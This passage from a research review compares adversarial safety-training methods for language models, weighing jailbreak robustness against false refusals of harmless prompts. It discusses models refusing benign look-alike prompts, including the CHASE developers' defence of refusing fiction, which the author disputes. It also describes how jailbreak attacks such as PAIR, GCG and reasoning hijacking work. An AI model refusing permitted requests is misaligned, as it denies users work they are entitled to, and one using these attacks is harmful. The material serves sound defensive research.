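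LAT's results vary the most. The Zephyr version with the KL penalty refused few benign prompts that look harmful, but at least one attack still worked on nearly every harmful request. The version trained on UltraChat's answers refused most of the benign prompts and lost much of its general ability. On Llama 3, the released model answered 63.6% of the questions and the retrained model answered 84.4%, but the retrained model was also easier to attack.

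XSTest's unsafe questions show whether the models were still telling the two kinds apart. Dékány and colleagues asked several Zephyr versions 40 of these questions without any attack. Undefended Zephyr gave harmful answers to 25% of them, and R2D2 and the released CAT model gave none. A simple measure of discrimination subtracts this rate from the share of safe questions answered:

| | Safe questions answered (%) | Unsafe questions with harmful answers (%) | Difference |
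|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8 | 25.0 | 73.8 |
| with CAT, released | 50.8 | 0 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 33.6 | 0 | 33.6 |

By this measure, both trained models were worse than Zephyr at separating safe questions from unsafe ones. Both gained 25 points on the unsafe questions but lost 48 and 65 points on the safe ones. The measure weights the two errors equally, although a harmful answer may do far more damage than a refusal. It also leaves out requests that use adversarial attacks, which are the reason for adversarial training.

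Hu and colleagues also tested CAT and LAT on XSTest. On Llama 3 8B, the undefended model answered 66.0% of the benign prompts, their modified version of CAT answered 46.4% and the released LAT model answered 44.4%. On Qwen2.5 14B, CAT lowered the share answered from 74.8% to 54.4%. The standard error of these differences is a little over 4 points, so the drops of about 20 points are very unlikely to be chance, but the 2-point gap between CAT and LAT on Llama 3 is too small to distinguish from chance.

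Neither paper includes a model trained on refusals alone, so we can't tell how much of these losses the attacker caused. Ordinary refusal training could account for a substantial share, since Lu and colleagues' models were trained without an attacker and still refused many look-alikes.

Both groups were also promoting their own methods. But those methods refused many XSTest questions too, so there is no sign that either group chose a test to make its own method look good.

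### Why does the same model get such different scores?

Three papers tested the released LAT version of Llama 3 8B on XSTest. For comparison, the first row of the table gives Sheshadri and colleagues' result on their own requests, averaged over three training runs.

| Tested by | Test | Undefended | With LAT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | GPT-4's benign requests | 100 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
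| Yu and colleagues | XSTest, 100 prompts | 97.2 | 98.0 | +0.8 |
| *MIXAT* | XSTest, 250 prompts | 98.0 | 63.6 | −34.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | XSTest, 250 prompts | 66.0 | 44.4 | −21.6 |

The three XSTest results can't all describe the model's behaviour under the same conditions. If the model answers 63.6% of the 250 questions, it would almost never score 98.0% on a random 100 of them. Differences in training can't explain the gap because the weights were the same.

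One likely cause is the way Yu and colleagues scored the answers. They used three judge models that other researchers had fine-tuned to assess whether an output is safe. A polite refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless question are both safe, so a judge that checks only for harm would rate them the same. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they turned the judges' verdicts into a compliance rate. If the judges missed refusals, the rate would still be about right for undefended Llama 3, which refuses very few of these questions, but much too high for a model that refuses many.

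The system message is another possible cause. *AdversariaLLM* points out that a model trained with one system message may be overcautious with that message and refuse less under a different one. If the undefended model barely reacts to the change, two tests could have similar baselines but very different scores for the trained model. *AdversariaLLM* also reports that some commonly used chat templates differ from the model makers' own, which could have a similar effect.

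If scoring is the cause, the rest of the ReFAT paper's XSTest results are doubtful as well. The scoring could have missed as many refusals in ReFAT's 97.6% on Llama 3 as it apparently did in LAT's 98.0%. The difference between methods may still be informative, since R2D2 scored lowest on both models despite the insensitive test. A separate check on MMLU questions also supports the milder results for R2D2. Yu and colleagues' R2D2 models refused at most 14 of 5,700 questions, compared with 308 refusals by the released R2D2 model in Xhonneux and colleagues' test. Retraining from chat models with different data may have produced an R2D2 that actually refuses less.

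The two larger tests gave different results for the undefended Llama 3. It answered 98.0% of the questions in *MIXAT* but 66.0% in Hu and colleagues' test, a difference of 80 questions out of 250. Dékány and colleagues checked only for refusals, while Hu and colleagues describe their score as a measure of helpfulness, so they may have counted some partial or unhelpful answers as failures. Scoring differences could plausibly produce a gap this large, since changing the scoring method in Röttger and colleagues' tests changed one model's refusal rate by more than 20 points.

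The two tests' results are much closer when each model's answers are counted as a proportion of its baseline's. The LAT model answered 65% as many questions as its baseline in one test and 67% as many in the other. For CAT on Llama 3, the proportions were 49% and 70%, but the tests used different CAT models, and the KL penalty in Hu and colleagues' version may have reduced its refusals.

The released LAT model probably refuses about a third of the look-alikes that its baseline would answer, since two groups that used different scoring agree on this. No one has checked ReFAT this way in either test. Measuring how much the attacker adds to false refusals in any of these methods would require training a refusal-only control on the same data, then running both models with the same system message and a judge that detects refusals. *AdversariaLLM* already includes XSTest and the hard subset of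 OR-Bench, so testing the models would be easier than training the control.

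## Does training on a wider range of attacks help, and what does it cost?

Training on a wider range of attacks makes models harder to jailbreak, though nearly all the evidence comes from the teams that developed the methods. When Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, they suggested that training might need to include several kinds of attack. Five later methods follow that idea. MixAT and distributional adversarial training (DAT) widen the range of prompts that CAT perturbs. CHASE and online self-play train an attacker along with the model, and AdvChain trains reasoning models to recover from planted mistakes.

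Models trained with MixAT, DAT and CHASE refuse far more of XSTest's safe questions than undefended models do. Self-play and AdvChain barely changed that refusal rate, but many attacks still worked after self-play training, and AdvChain was tested only on fixed sets of prompts.

### Rewording requests before perturbing them

CAT looks for damaging perturbations close to a plain harmful request. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in *MIXAT*, first has another language model reword the request persuasively, using the PAP attack, and then looks close to the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of a request x, the attacker may use anything in

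$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

About half of the training batches use reworded requests and the rest use plain ones. The losses and benign data are the same as CAT's. Each update takes about 50% longer than one of CAT's, but Dékány and colleagues make 300 updates instead of 760. Training Zephyr 7B therefore took four hours on two A100s, compared with almost seven for CAT.

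The table gives, as percentages, each model's at-least-one attack success rate over seven tests (plain requests and six attacks) and the share of XSTest's 250 safe questions that the model answered.

| Model | At least one attack: undefended | CAT | MixAT | XSTest answered: undefended | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 15 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 95 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
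| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 25 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

These success rates come from only 40 harmful requests, but the gap between CAT and MixAT is much too large to be due to chance. In a test on 240 requests that left out GCG and human-written jailbreaks, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests against the Zephyr model trained with MixAT and 56.2% against the one trained with CAT. The test attacks favour MixAT because they include PAP, which it used in training. But TAP and PAIR were not in its training, and each succeeded on at most 10% of requests against every MixAT model except Mistral.

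All six models answered far fewer safe questions after MixAT than before it. Four of them answered 8 to 14 points fewer with MixAT than with CAT, and the other two answered more. Zephyr was one of those two, but its result is hard to trust because retraining with other random seeds moved the score by up to 26 points. MixAT also lowered MT-Bench scores more than CAT did on every model except Zephyr. Llama 3's score, on a scale of 100, fell from 73.3 to 65.7 with CAT and to 55.6 with MixAT, although its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points with MixAT.

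Training on the rewordings without perturbations caused few false refusals on some models but gave poor protection. Zephyr trained this way answered 94.0% of the safe questions, but at least one attack still worked on 77.5% of the harmful requests. Qwen2.5 32B answered 92.0% of the safe questions, but at least one attack worked on every harmful request, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% before training to 55% after. The perturbations therefore seem to cause most of the false refusals, but the robustness depends on them.

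One result suggests that this cost may be avoidable. Dékány and colleagues also trained a Zephyr model in which every harmful request was both reworded and perturbed. It answered 93.6% of the safe questions, and at least one attack succeeded on only 12.5% of harmful requests. They say that the proportion of reworded requests doesn't significantly affect usefulness, and they don't discuss this model's XSTest score. The score comes from a single training run, and a model trained with 90% of requests reworded answered only 53.6% of the safe questions, so the higher score could be due to chance. The experiment would be worth repeating on other models.

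The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks against the original model and reused them throughout training, the at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. Adding a 10% share of GCG suffixes lowered the rate to 7.5% on Zephyr, 15% on Llama 3 and 5% on Qwen2.5 14B, but made training about eight times slower.

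### Generating requests from harmful answers

MixAT's rewordings all come from one list of 40 persuasion strategies. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail because their training prompts cover too little of natural language. DAT is meant to cover more by using a diffusion language model, which can take an answer and generate prompts that might have led to it.

For each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, Hu and colleagues gave a diffusion model the start of a compliant answer and had it generate 1,000 prompts. They ran these on the model they wanted to defend and, for each request, kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts with their modified version of CAT, which includes a KL penalty.

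They justify the method with a bound on the gap between the model's average worst-case loss on real prompts and the same average on prompts from the diffusion model:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here the loss lies between −M and M, and ε measures how much the generated prompts for a given answer differ from real ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two averages of such a loss can't differ by more than 2M, so the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate ε. The theorem also doesn't quite match their training, because they used the most successful 1.6% of the generated prompts instead of a random sample and removed the cut-off from the away loss. Without the cut-off, that loss has no lower limit, so there is no finite M.

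The table shows the experiments' attack success rates on 100 requests and the share of safe XSTest questions answered, both in per cent. "At least one" also counts repeated plain requests.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
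| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

As with MixAT, neither part is enough alone. Llama 3 trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbations resisted the diffusion attack but not Best-of-N.

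DAT has by far the lowest at-least-one rates, but only because it resists the diffusion attack, which generates prompts the same way DAT's training does. On Llama 3, the other attacks together broke at most 10% of requests against MixAT and at least 8% against DAT, so DAT has no clear advantage against these attacks. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with the example of models that refuse a request but answer it when it is put in the past tense or another language. Their main results don't include either kind of rewording, so we don't know whether DAT helps with these failures.

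The diffusion attack, which resembled neither MixAT's rewordings nor its suffixes, succeeded on 77% and 75% of requests by itself. Dékány and colleagues had measured at-least-one rates of 15% and 5% for this version of MixAT on the same two base models, so MixAT also looks less robust than their results suggested.

DAT's extra coverage seems to have added few false refusals beyond CAT's. The two methods have identical XSTest scores on Llama 3, and the 8-point gap on Qwen2.5 is less than two standard errors. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of diffusion prompts per request from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe questions answered stayed near 40%.

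Training on more prompts helped only if the prompts were successful attacks. After training on the 16 least successful prompts per request, the attack still worked 61% of the time, more often than after training on the single most successful prompt.

Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. They say that DAT stays as robust as the older methods even when the model answers nearly as many safe questions as the original model. But they tested this only with the diffusion attack, which succeeded against the older methods 77% to 94% of the time, so DAT may offer little protection against that attack at that setting.

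### Training the attacker too

MixAT and DAT both rely on attacks that someone has already designed. With reinforcement learning, an attacker can look for its own. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, train a 14-billion-parameter model to reword harmful requests without showing it any jailbreaks. They reward each rewording with

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

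where S is zero if the target model refuses and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing its answer is, and I measures how well the answer serves the original harmful request. Multiplying the scores stops the attacker from earning a reward by asking for something harmless, since I would then be close to zero.

Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, by reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewordings that had worked. Any refusal received a much higher reward than any compliant answer. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewordings. They then fine-tuned it on its best refusals and on helpful answers to ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset. They ran this two-stage cycle three times.

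The self-play method of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, differs from CHASE mainly because it penalises the defender for refusing harmless prompts. Half of its 26,000 starting prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The attacker rewords half of each type and earns a reward for keeping the original intent. A judge model checks every exchange, and each player reasons in text the other can't see. The model also trains on 30,000 of its own helpful answers to keep it good at conversation.

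#### Did the trained attackers help?

CHASE includes a good test of whether the range of attacks matters. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender the same way, but with PAIR prompts instead of their attacker's rewordings. The table gives StrongReject scores averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests. The score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer, so it isn't a success rate.

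| Attack | Undefended | Trained on PAIR | CHASE, one cycle | CHASE, three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Training on PAIR gave excellent protection against PAIR but almost none against other attacks, whose mean score fell by 9%. One cycle of CHASE reduced that mean by 51%, which is strong evidence that training on a wider range of attacks makes robustness generalise better. However, an attacker who can choose the best method does about as well against either model, with PAIR scoring 0.51 against one cycle of CHASE and PAP scoring 0.54 against the model trained on PAIR. CHASE looks much better after three cycles, when no attack averages more than 0.25.

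Some of the improvement may come from worse answers rather than more refusals. On one of the two sets, the CHASE defender refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before training and after one cycle, yet its score fell by 20%. Its MT-Bench score also dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, so it had become less useful in general.

Self-play's gains are smaller. On three Qwen2.5 models, PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51%, to between 11% and 19%, and AutoDAN's fell by 13% to 40%. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell from 88% to 62% on the 3B model, from 88% to 80% on the 7B model and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model. Liu and colleagues used 50 requests for this attack, so the drops on the two larger models could easily be chance.

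They also trained Qwen2.5 14B on the same kinds of prompts without an attacker rewording them. Jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training without the attacker, and 37.2% after training with it, so the attacker accounts for about a third of the total improvement. On HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks, the attacker made a difference of only 2 percentage points.

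Training the attacker and defender together, known as self-play, kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic for 86% of its prompts, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

#### What happened to false refusals?

CHASE and self-play had opposite effects on false refusals in the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 92.4% of XSTest's safe questions before self-play and 94.9% after it, but 44.4% after one cycle of CHASE. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report a score for the model before CHASE, but it must be close to the 92.4% that Liu and colleagues measured and the 94.4% that Dékány and colleagues measured. CHASE therefore lowered the score by about 50 points. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no XSTest score for the second and third cycles, so we don't know whether the much lower attack scores in those cycles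 came with still more false refusals.

Self-play's reward for answering harmless prompts is the obvious explanation for the difference, but it doesn't entirely prevent false refusals from increasing. All five of Liu and colleagues' models refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. Refusals rose from 1.6% to 6.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8% to 19.4% on a version of that model whose refusals had been removed beforehand. That version also lost 6.8 points on XSTest, while the four ordinary models gained between 0.7 and 2.5.

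A version of Llama 3.1 with neither the hidden reasoning nor the training on helpful answers answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Since the full method adds both, it isn't clear which of them prevented the refusals.

CHASE's defender refused none of 100 held-out Alpaca prompts. Its developers present this as complete preservation of helpfulness, but the defender had trained on helpful answers to other Alpaca prompts, and few ordinary instructions resemble harmful ones. The balance of the training data is also unclear. The developers describe harmful and benign examples as equally common, but they also describe the data as equal parts refused rewordings, refused plain requests and benign answers, which would make harmful examples twice as common.

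### Is it reasonable for CHASE's defender to refuse fiction?

The 44.4% average combines very different rates for XSTest's ten types of safe question, with 25 questions of each type:

| Type of safe question | Answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96 |
| Definitions | 76 |
| Historical events | 68 |
| Words with a second, violent meaning | 44 |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 44 |
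| Real discrimination against nonsensical groups | 40 |
| Harmless targets | 28 |
| Figurative language | 24 |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16 |
| Harmless contexts, such as video games | 8 |

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this pattern is a strength. During training, their attacker came to use fictional settings because these got past the model's refusals, so the defender became more likely to refuse requests that used them. They cite Yi Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that 98% of jailbreak prompts in circulation involve some form of pretending. They also quote XSTest's developers, Röttger and colleagues, as saying that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings may be worthwhile if it eliminates simple jailbreaks.

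The argument applies to only some of the false refusals. Two of the ten question types involve fiction or games, and they account for 44 of the 139 refusals. Markasserithodi and colleagues put figurative language and harmless targets in the same group as these two types, but a figure of speech is not a fictional setting. Refusing the figurative and harmless-target questions looks more like lexical overfitting, the reaction to alarming words that Röttger and colleagues describe. The defender also refused about a quarter of the questions about definitions and a third of those about historical events.

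Refusing fiction also did not eliminate simple jailbreaks. On JailbreakBench, human-written prompts that ask the model to play a role still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The defender refused 99% of XSTest's unsafe questions, but those questions contain no jailbreak attempt.

### Training a reasoning model to correct itself

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a mistake partway through can change the outcome. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, call this a snowball effect. In chains from DeepSeek-R1 7B that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, they found that the steps became steadily more harmful. They found a similar shift from helpfulness to refusal on harmless prompts. Because they selected chains that started well and ended badly, some decline was inevitable. The analysis shows how these failures develop, but it doesn't measure how common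 they are.

AdvChain fine-tunes a model on chains of thought that contain a mistake and its correction, whereas the usual approach uses flawless chains that recognise a harmful request and refuse it. For 800 harmful requests, another model inserts a passage that starts to justify complying, followed by one that corrects the error and returns to refusing. For 200 harmless prompts, the inserted mistake is an unnecessary worry about safety. For example, the reasoning about a video game question might start to treat it as a request to hurt someone, then correct this because no real person is involved, and go on to answer.

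AdvChain does not search for the model's weaknesses during training, so it is more like refusal training on unusual examples than like R2D2 or CAT.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters. The table shows two of them, with STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 as examples of conventional training. RealSafe-R1 used about 15 times as much data. All figures are percentages. The hijacking attack gives the model the start of a reasoning chain that has already turned towards complying.

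| Model | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Hijacking attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 7B** | 51.0 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvChain | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | 24.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| STAR-1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 26.8 |
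| AdvChain | 4.0 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 12.5 |

The reduction in over-refusal that Zhu and colleagues report for AdvChain is only relative to conventional training. Both AdvChain models refused three or four more safe questions out of 250 than the models they started from, a difference so small that AdvChain may have had no effect on this test. That is still a much better result than 42.0% or 66.4%.

It isn't clear that the planted mistakes are what prevents false refusals. AdvChain's data include 200 harmless prompts with helpful answers, which might prevent false refusals even without a planted worry. Zhu and colleagues varied the proportions of the two kinds of example and found that more harmless prompts led to fewer false refusals, which is consistent with either explanation. Training a model on the same prompts with flawless chains would settle the question.

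The robustness results also have limits. Zhu and colleagues built the hijacking attack's 150 examples from the undefended DeepSeek model's chains and didn't tune them to AdvChain, though they call the attack adaptive. The examples also closely resemble AdvChain's own training data. The jailbreaks come from fixed datasets, and the tests didn't include a search attack such as GCG or PAIR against the trained models. AdvChain also trains the model to reproduce the whole chain, including the passage that justifies complying. The judge read only the final answer, so the success rates would miss harmful material in the reasoning.

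### How do the costs compare?

The table puts the XSTest results beside the scores of the undefended models, using base models that several papers share where possible.

| Base model | Method | Answered before (%) | Answered after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MixAT | 94.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CHASE | not reported | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-play | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 99.2 | 40.4 |
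| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 74.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Self-play | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | AdvChain | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | AdvChain | 89.2 | 87.5 |

None of the five papers includes OR-Bench's hard subset in its main results. Liu and colleagues report an OR-Bench column, but it covers the toxic control prompts, which a model should refuse.

Self-play has the best false refusal results, but we can't tell how its robustness compares with MixAT's. Against undefended Qwen2.5 14B, the PAIR attack succeeded on 21.8% of requests in Liu and colleagues' tests and 82.5% in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so Liu and colleagues evidently ran a much weaker version. After training, the rates were 10.8% for Liu and colleagues' self-play model and 7.5% for Dékány and colleagues' MixAT model, but the weaker version might succeed even less often against MixAT. Testing both models with the same attacks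 would show whether self-play, which causes fewer false refusals, also gives weaker protection.

### Do the results hold on larger models and in outside tests?

The largest model in these experiments is Qwen2.5 32B, which Dékány and colleagues trained with MixAT. The DAT and self-play experiments use models of up to 14 billion parameters, CHASE uses a single 8-billion-parameter defender, and AdvChain uses models of up to 7 billion.

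Within that range, larger models still refused many safe questions. MixAT's 32B model answered 47.2% of them and its 14B model 40.4%, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. The larger model also had a lower at-least-one rate, but by only 3 requests out of 40. For self-play, the average improvement on tests of harmful requests grew from 33% at 3B to 45% at 14B, while the drop against multi-turn attacks was largest on the smallest model.

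Among these papers, only MixAT has an outside test. Hu and colleagues didn't tune the diffusion attack to MixAT, but the attack still succeeded on about three-quarters of the requests. An attacker who did tune it might succeed more often.

Of the other methods, CHASE came closest to being tested adaptively, because its own developers kept training their attacker against the improved defender. By the third cycle, the attacker avoided a refusal on 76% of its attempts, up from 51% in the first, but the average harmfulness score of the answers fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The lower score is encouraging, although a different attacker might find other weaknesses.

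None of the five papers involves training a frontier model. They do not show whether any frontier developer's 2026 documents report both this kind of training and a refusal rate on benign prompts.

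## Which training choices determine the rate of false refusals?

The training losses, the benign data and the strength of the simulated attack all seem to affect the rate of false refusals, but few experiments measure that rate while changing only one of them at a time. Most of the evidence comes from comparing methods that differ in several ways at once.

### The away loss

The away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. In preliminary experiments with CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues found that this loss tended to dominate training, and the affected models generally stopped answering benign requests. The toward loss caused similar problems.

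The likely reason is that CAT's away loss keeps pushing at full strength after it has done its job. Let p be the probability of the harmful answer, q that of the refusal, and u that of the helpful answer to a benign prompt. If we treat each answer as a single token with its own logit z (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), the slopes of the three losses are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q)}{\partial z_q} = -(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log u)}{\partial z_u} = -(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial(\log p)}{\partial z_p} = 1-p$$

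The toward and utility slopes shrink as q and u approach 1, while the away slope grows to its maximum as p approaches 0. The away loss therefore accounts for a growing share of each update as training succeeds.

CAT's cut-offs are meant to prevent this. They are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2). Once a loss falls below its cut-off, any further fall counts for only a thousandth as much. For example, if the log-probability of a harmful answer fell from −5 to −45, then at CAT's weight of 0.5 the total loss would fall by 20 without a cut-off, enough to outweigh a very large rise in the utility loss. With the cut-off, it would fall by only 0.02.

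The inequality in the paper's formula is reversed. As written, it would weaken the away loss while the harmful answer is still likely and restore it to full strength once the answer becomes unlikely. The appendix describes the intended behaviour correctly, so this is probably just an error in the write-up, but anyone rebuilding CAT should check the code.

Xhonneux and colleagues give no refusal rates for CAT without the cut-offs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even with the cut-offs, Phi-3-Mini refused many harmless commands after CAT. Hu and colleagues leave the cut-offs out of their modified version of CAT.

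HarmBench's away loss fades once the harmful answer is improbable, so it can't dominate training in the same way. It should therefore cause fewer false refusals, but the evidence is mixed. Xhonneux and colleagues got a considerably worse trade-off with it, while Sheshadri and colleagues used it in LAT and produced a Llama 3 model that answered almost all of their benign requests. Its effect evidently depends on the rest of the training.

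### One refusal sentence for every request

CAT and CAPO train the model to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that". R2D2 also uses a single refusal. A model can lower its loss on such data by making that refusal more likely after any prompt. Refusals written for each request would make the model rely more on the prompt's content, at least after the refusal's opening words.

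The opening words of a refusal may matter most. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. Refusals written for different requests often begin the same way, so varying the refusals may not help much.

The available comparisons suggest that the fixed refusal sentence is not the main cause of false refusals. CAPO uses the same sentence as CAT, but Phi-3-Mini refused 10% of the HARMLESS commands after CAPO and 35% after CAT. Sheshadri and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat write the refusals for LAT's training data, and their released model still refused about a third of the look-alikes that its baseline would answer. A proper test would train the same model twice, changing only the refusals.

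### How much benign data, and in which loss?

A high ratio of benign to harmful training examples doesn't guarantee few false refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT and R2D2 both used seven benign examples for every harmful one, yet R2D2 refused far more harmless commands than Zephyr trained with CAT. CAPO used no benign data and still did better than CAT on Phi-3-Mini. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B without an attacker, using 20 ordinary examples for every refusal, and the model still refused two-thirds of a set of OR-Bench prompts. These models and tests differ too much to show the effect of the ratio itself.

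Ordinary conversations may be the wrong kind of data for preventing false refusals. They teach the model to answer ordinary prompts, and even this takes time. Early in the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Lu and colleagues measured a refusal probability of about 10% on one question about how hurricanes form. The average over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply.

LAT uses its benign data either for interleaved fine-tuning on UltraChat's answers or in a KL penalty. Suppose training gives a benign prompt a new probability s of opening with a refusal, where before it was close to zero, and scales down all other openings equally. Both losses then rise by

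$$-\log(1-s)$$

which is 0.11 when s is 0.1 and 0.69 when s is 0.5. The KL penalty therefore doesn't discourage new refusals any more strongly than fine-tuning does. It also preserves any false refusals the original model already made, which fine-tuning on helpful answers could remove.

Sheshadri and colleagues report no model trained both ways, so their results can't show which method causes fewer refusals. In Dékány and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, the KL version refused far fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it had almost no protection against attacks. The KL penalty may have kept false refusals low mainly by preventing the model from changing much.

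### Perturbation size and preference strength

A stronger simulated attack should make the model refuse a wider range of requests. Xhonneux and colleagues studied a related question by training seven versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO. They varied ε, the maximum size of the perturbation, and β, which sets how strongly the model must come to prefer the refusal. A smaller β requires a larger change, so the target is to multiply the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by about 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

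They measured robustness by the loss that GCG reached, where a high loss means the attack failed, and usefulness by the MMLU score. Appendix C gives these figures:

| Setting | GCG's loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| ε raised from 0.0125 to 0.1 | 14.9 → near 0 | 0 → 0.39 |
| β raised from 0 to 0.5 | 6.1 → 0.8 | 0.25 → 0.38 |

According to these figures, a larger perturbation ε made the model less robust and more useful. The main text reports the opposite. It is more plausible, because training against a stronger attack should help against GCG, but the paper doesn't resolve the contradiction. The figures and the main text agree that smaller values of β gave more robustness and lower MMLU scores.

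In both accounts, the more robust models had lower MMLU scores, but seven models are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and MMLU measures general ability rather than refusals. The lowest score was zero, while guessing would give about 0.25, so that model must have failed to give any usable answers. It may have refused the questions or produced nonsense.

Comparing MixAT models trained with and without perturbations gives better evidence that perturbations cause false refusals, but it doesn't show how the rate of false refusals grows with perturbation size.

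### Adding look-alike prompts to the training data

The obvious way to reduce false refusals is to train the model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. Yu and colleagues added 150 such prompts from XSTest to ReFAT's 10,000 other examples, but they don't report results for a model trained without them.

Lu and colleagues tested this remedy in ordinary refusal training and found that it did little. They added XSTest's look-alikes to the fine-tuning data for three models and then tested the models on XSTest. Even on prompts that overlapped with the training data, the share the models answered rose by only 2, 8 and 5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, the share answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5 7B, stayed at 59% for Llama 3 8B and fell from 72% to 69% for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

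These results make it less likely that 150 XSTest examples account for most of ReFAT's high XSTest score. The comparison is loose, however, because Lu and colleagues started from models without chat training, whereas ReFAT starts from chat models that already answer most harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Contrastive refinement

In March 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed a different use for the same look-alikes, called discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR). DCR adds a short stage before refusal training that teaches the model to represent look-alikes and harmful prompts differently, but not to answer or refuse anything.

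The training data are 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, and 500 harmful prompts. The training compares pairs of prompts by the cosine similarity of the model's hidden states at a middle layer (layer 13 in the Qwen models and 15 in Llama 3). It pushes a safe and a harmful prompt apart if their similarity is above 0.25, and pulls two prompts of the same kind together if their similarity is below 0.75. Pairs further past their threshold get more weight, so a safe-harmful pair with a similarity of 0.9 counts 13 times as much as one at 0.3. The layers after the middle one stay frozen. This stage takes less than a minute, and ordinary refusal training follows.

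Lu and colleagues argue that refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes because the two produce similar gradients. The contrastive stage is meant to reduce this similarity. They measured it on 25 prompts of each kind and found that it fell substantially after that stage.

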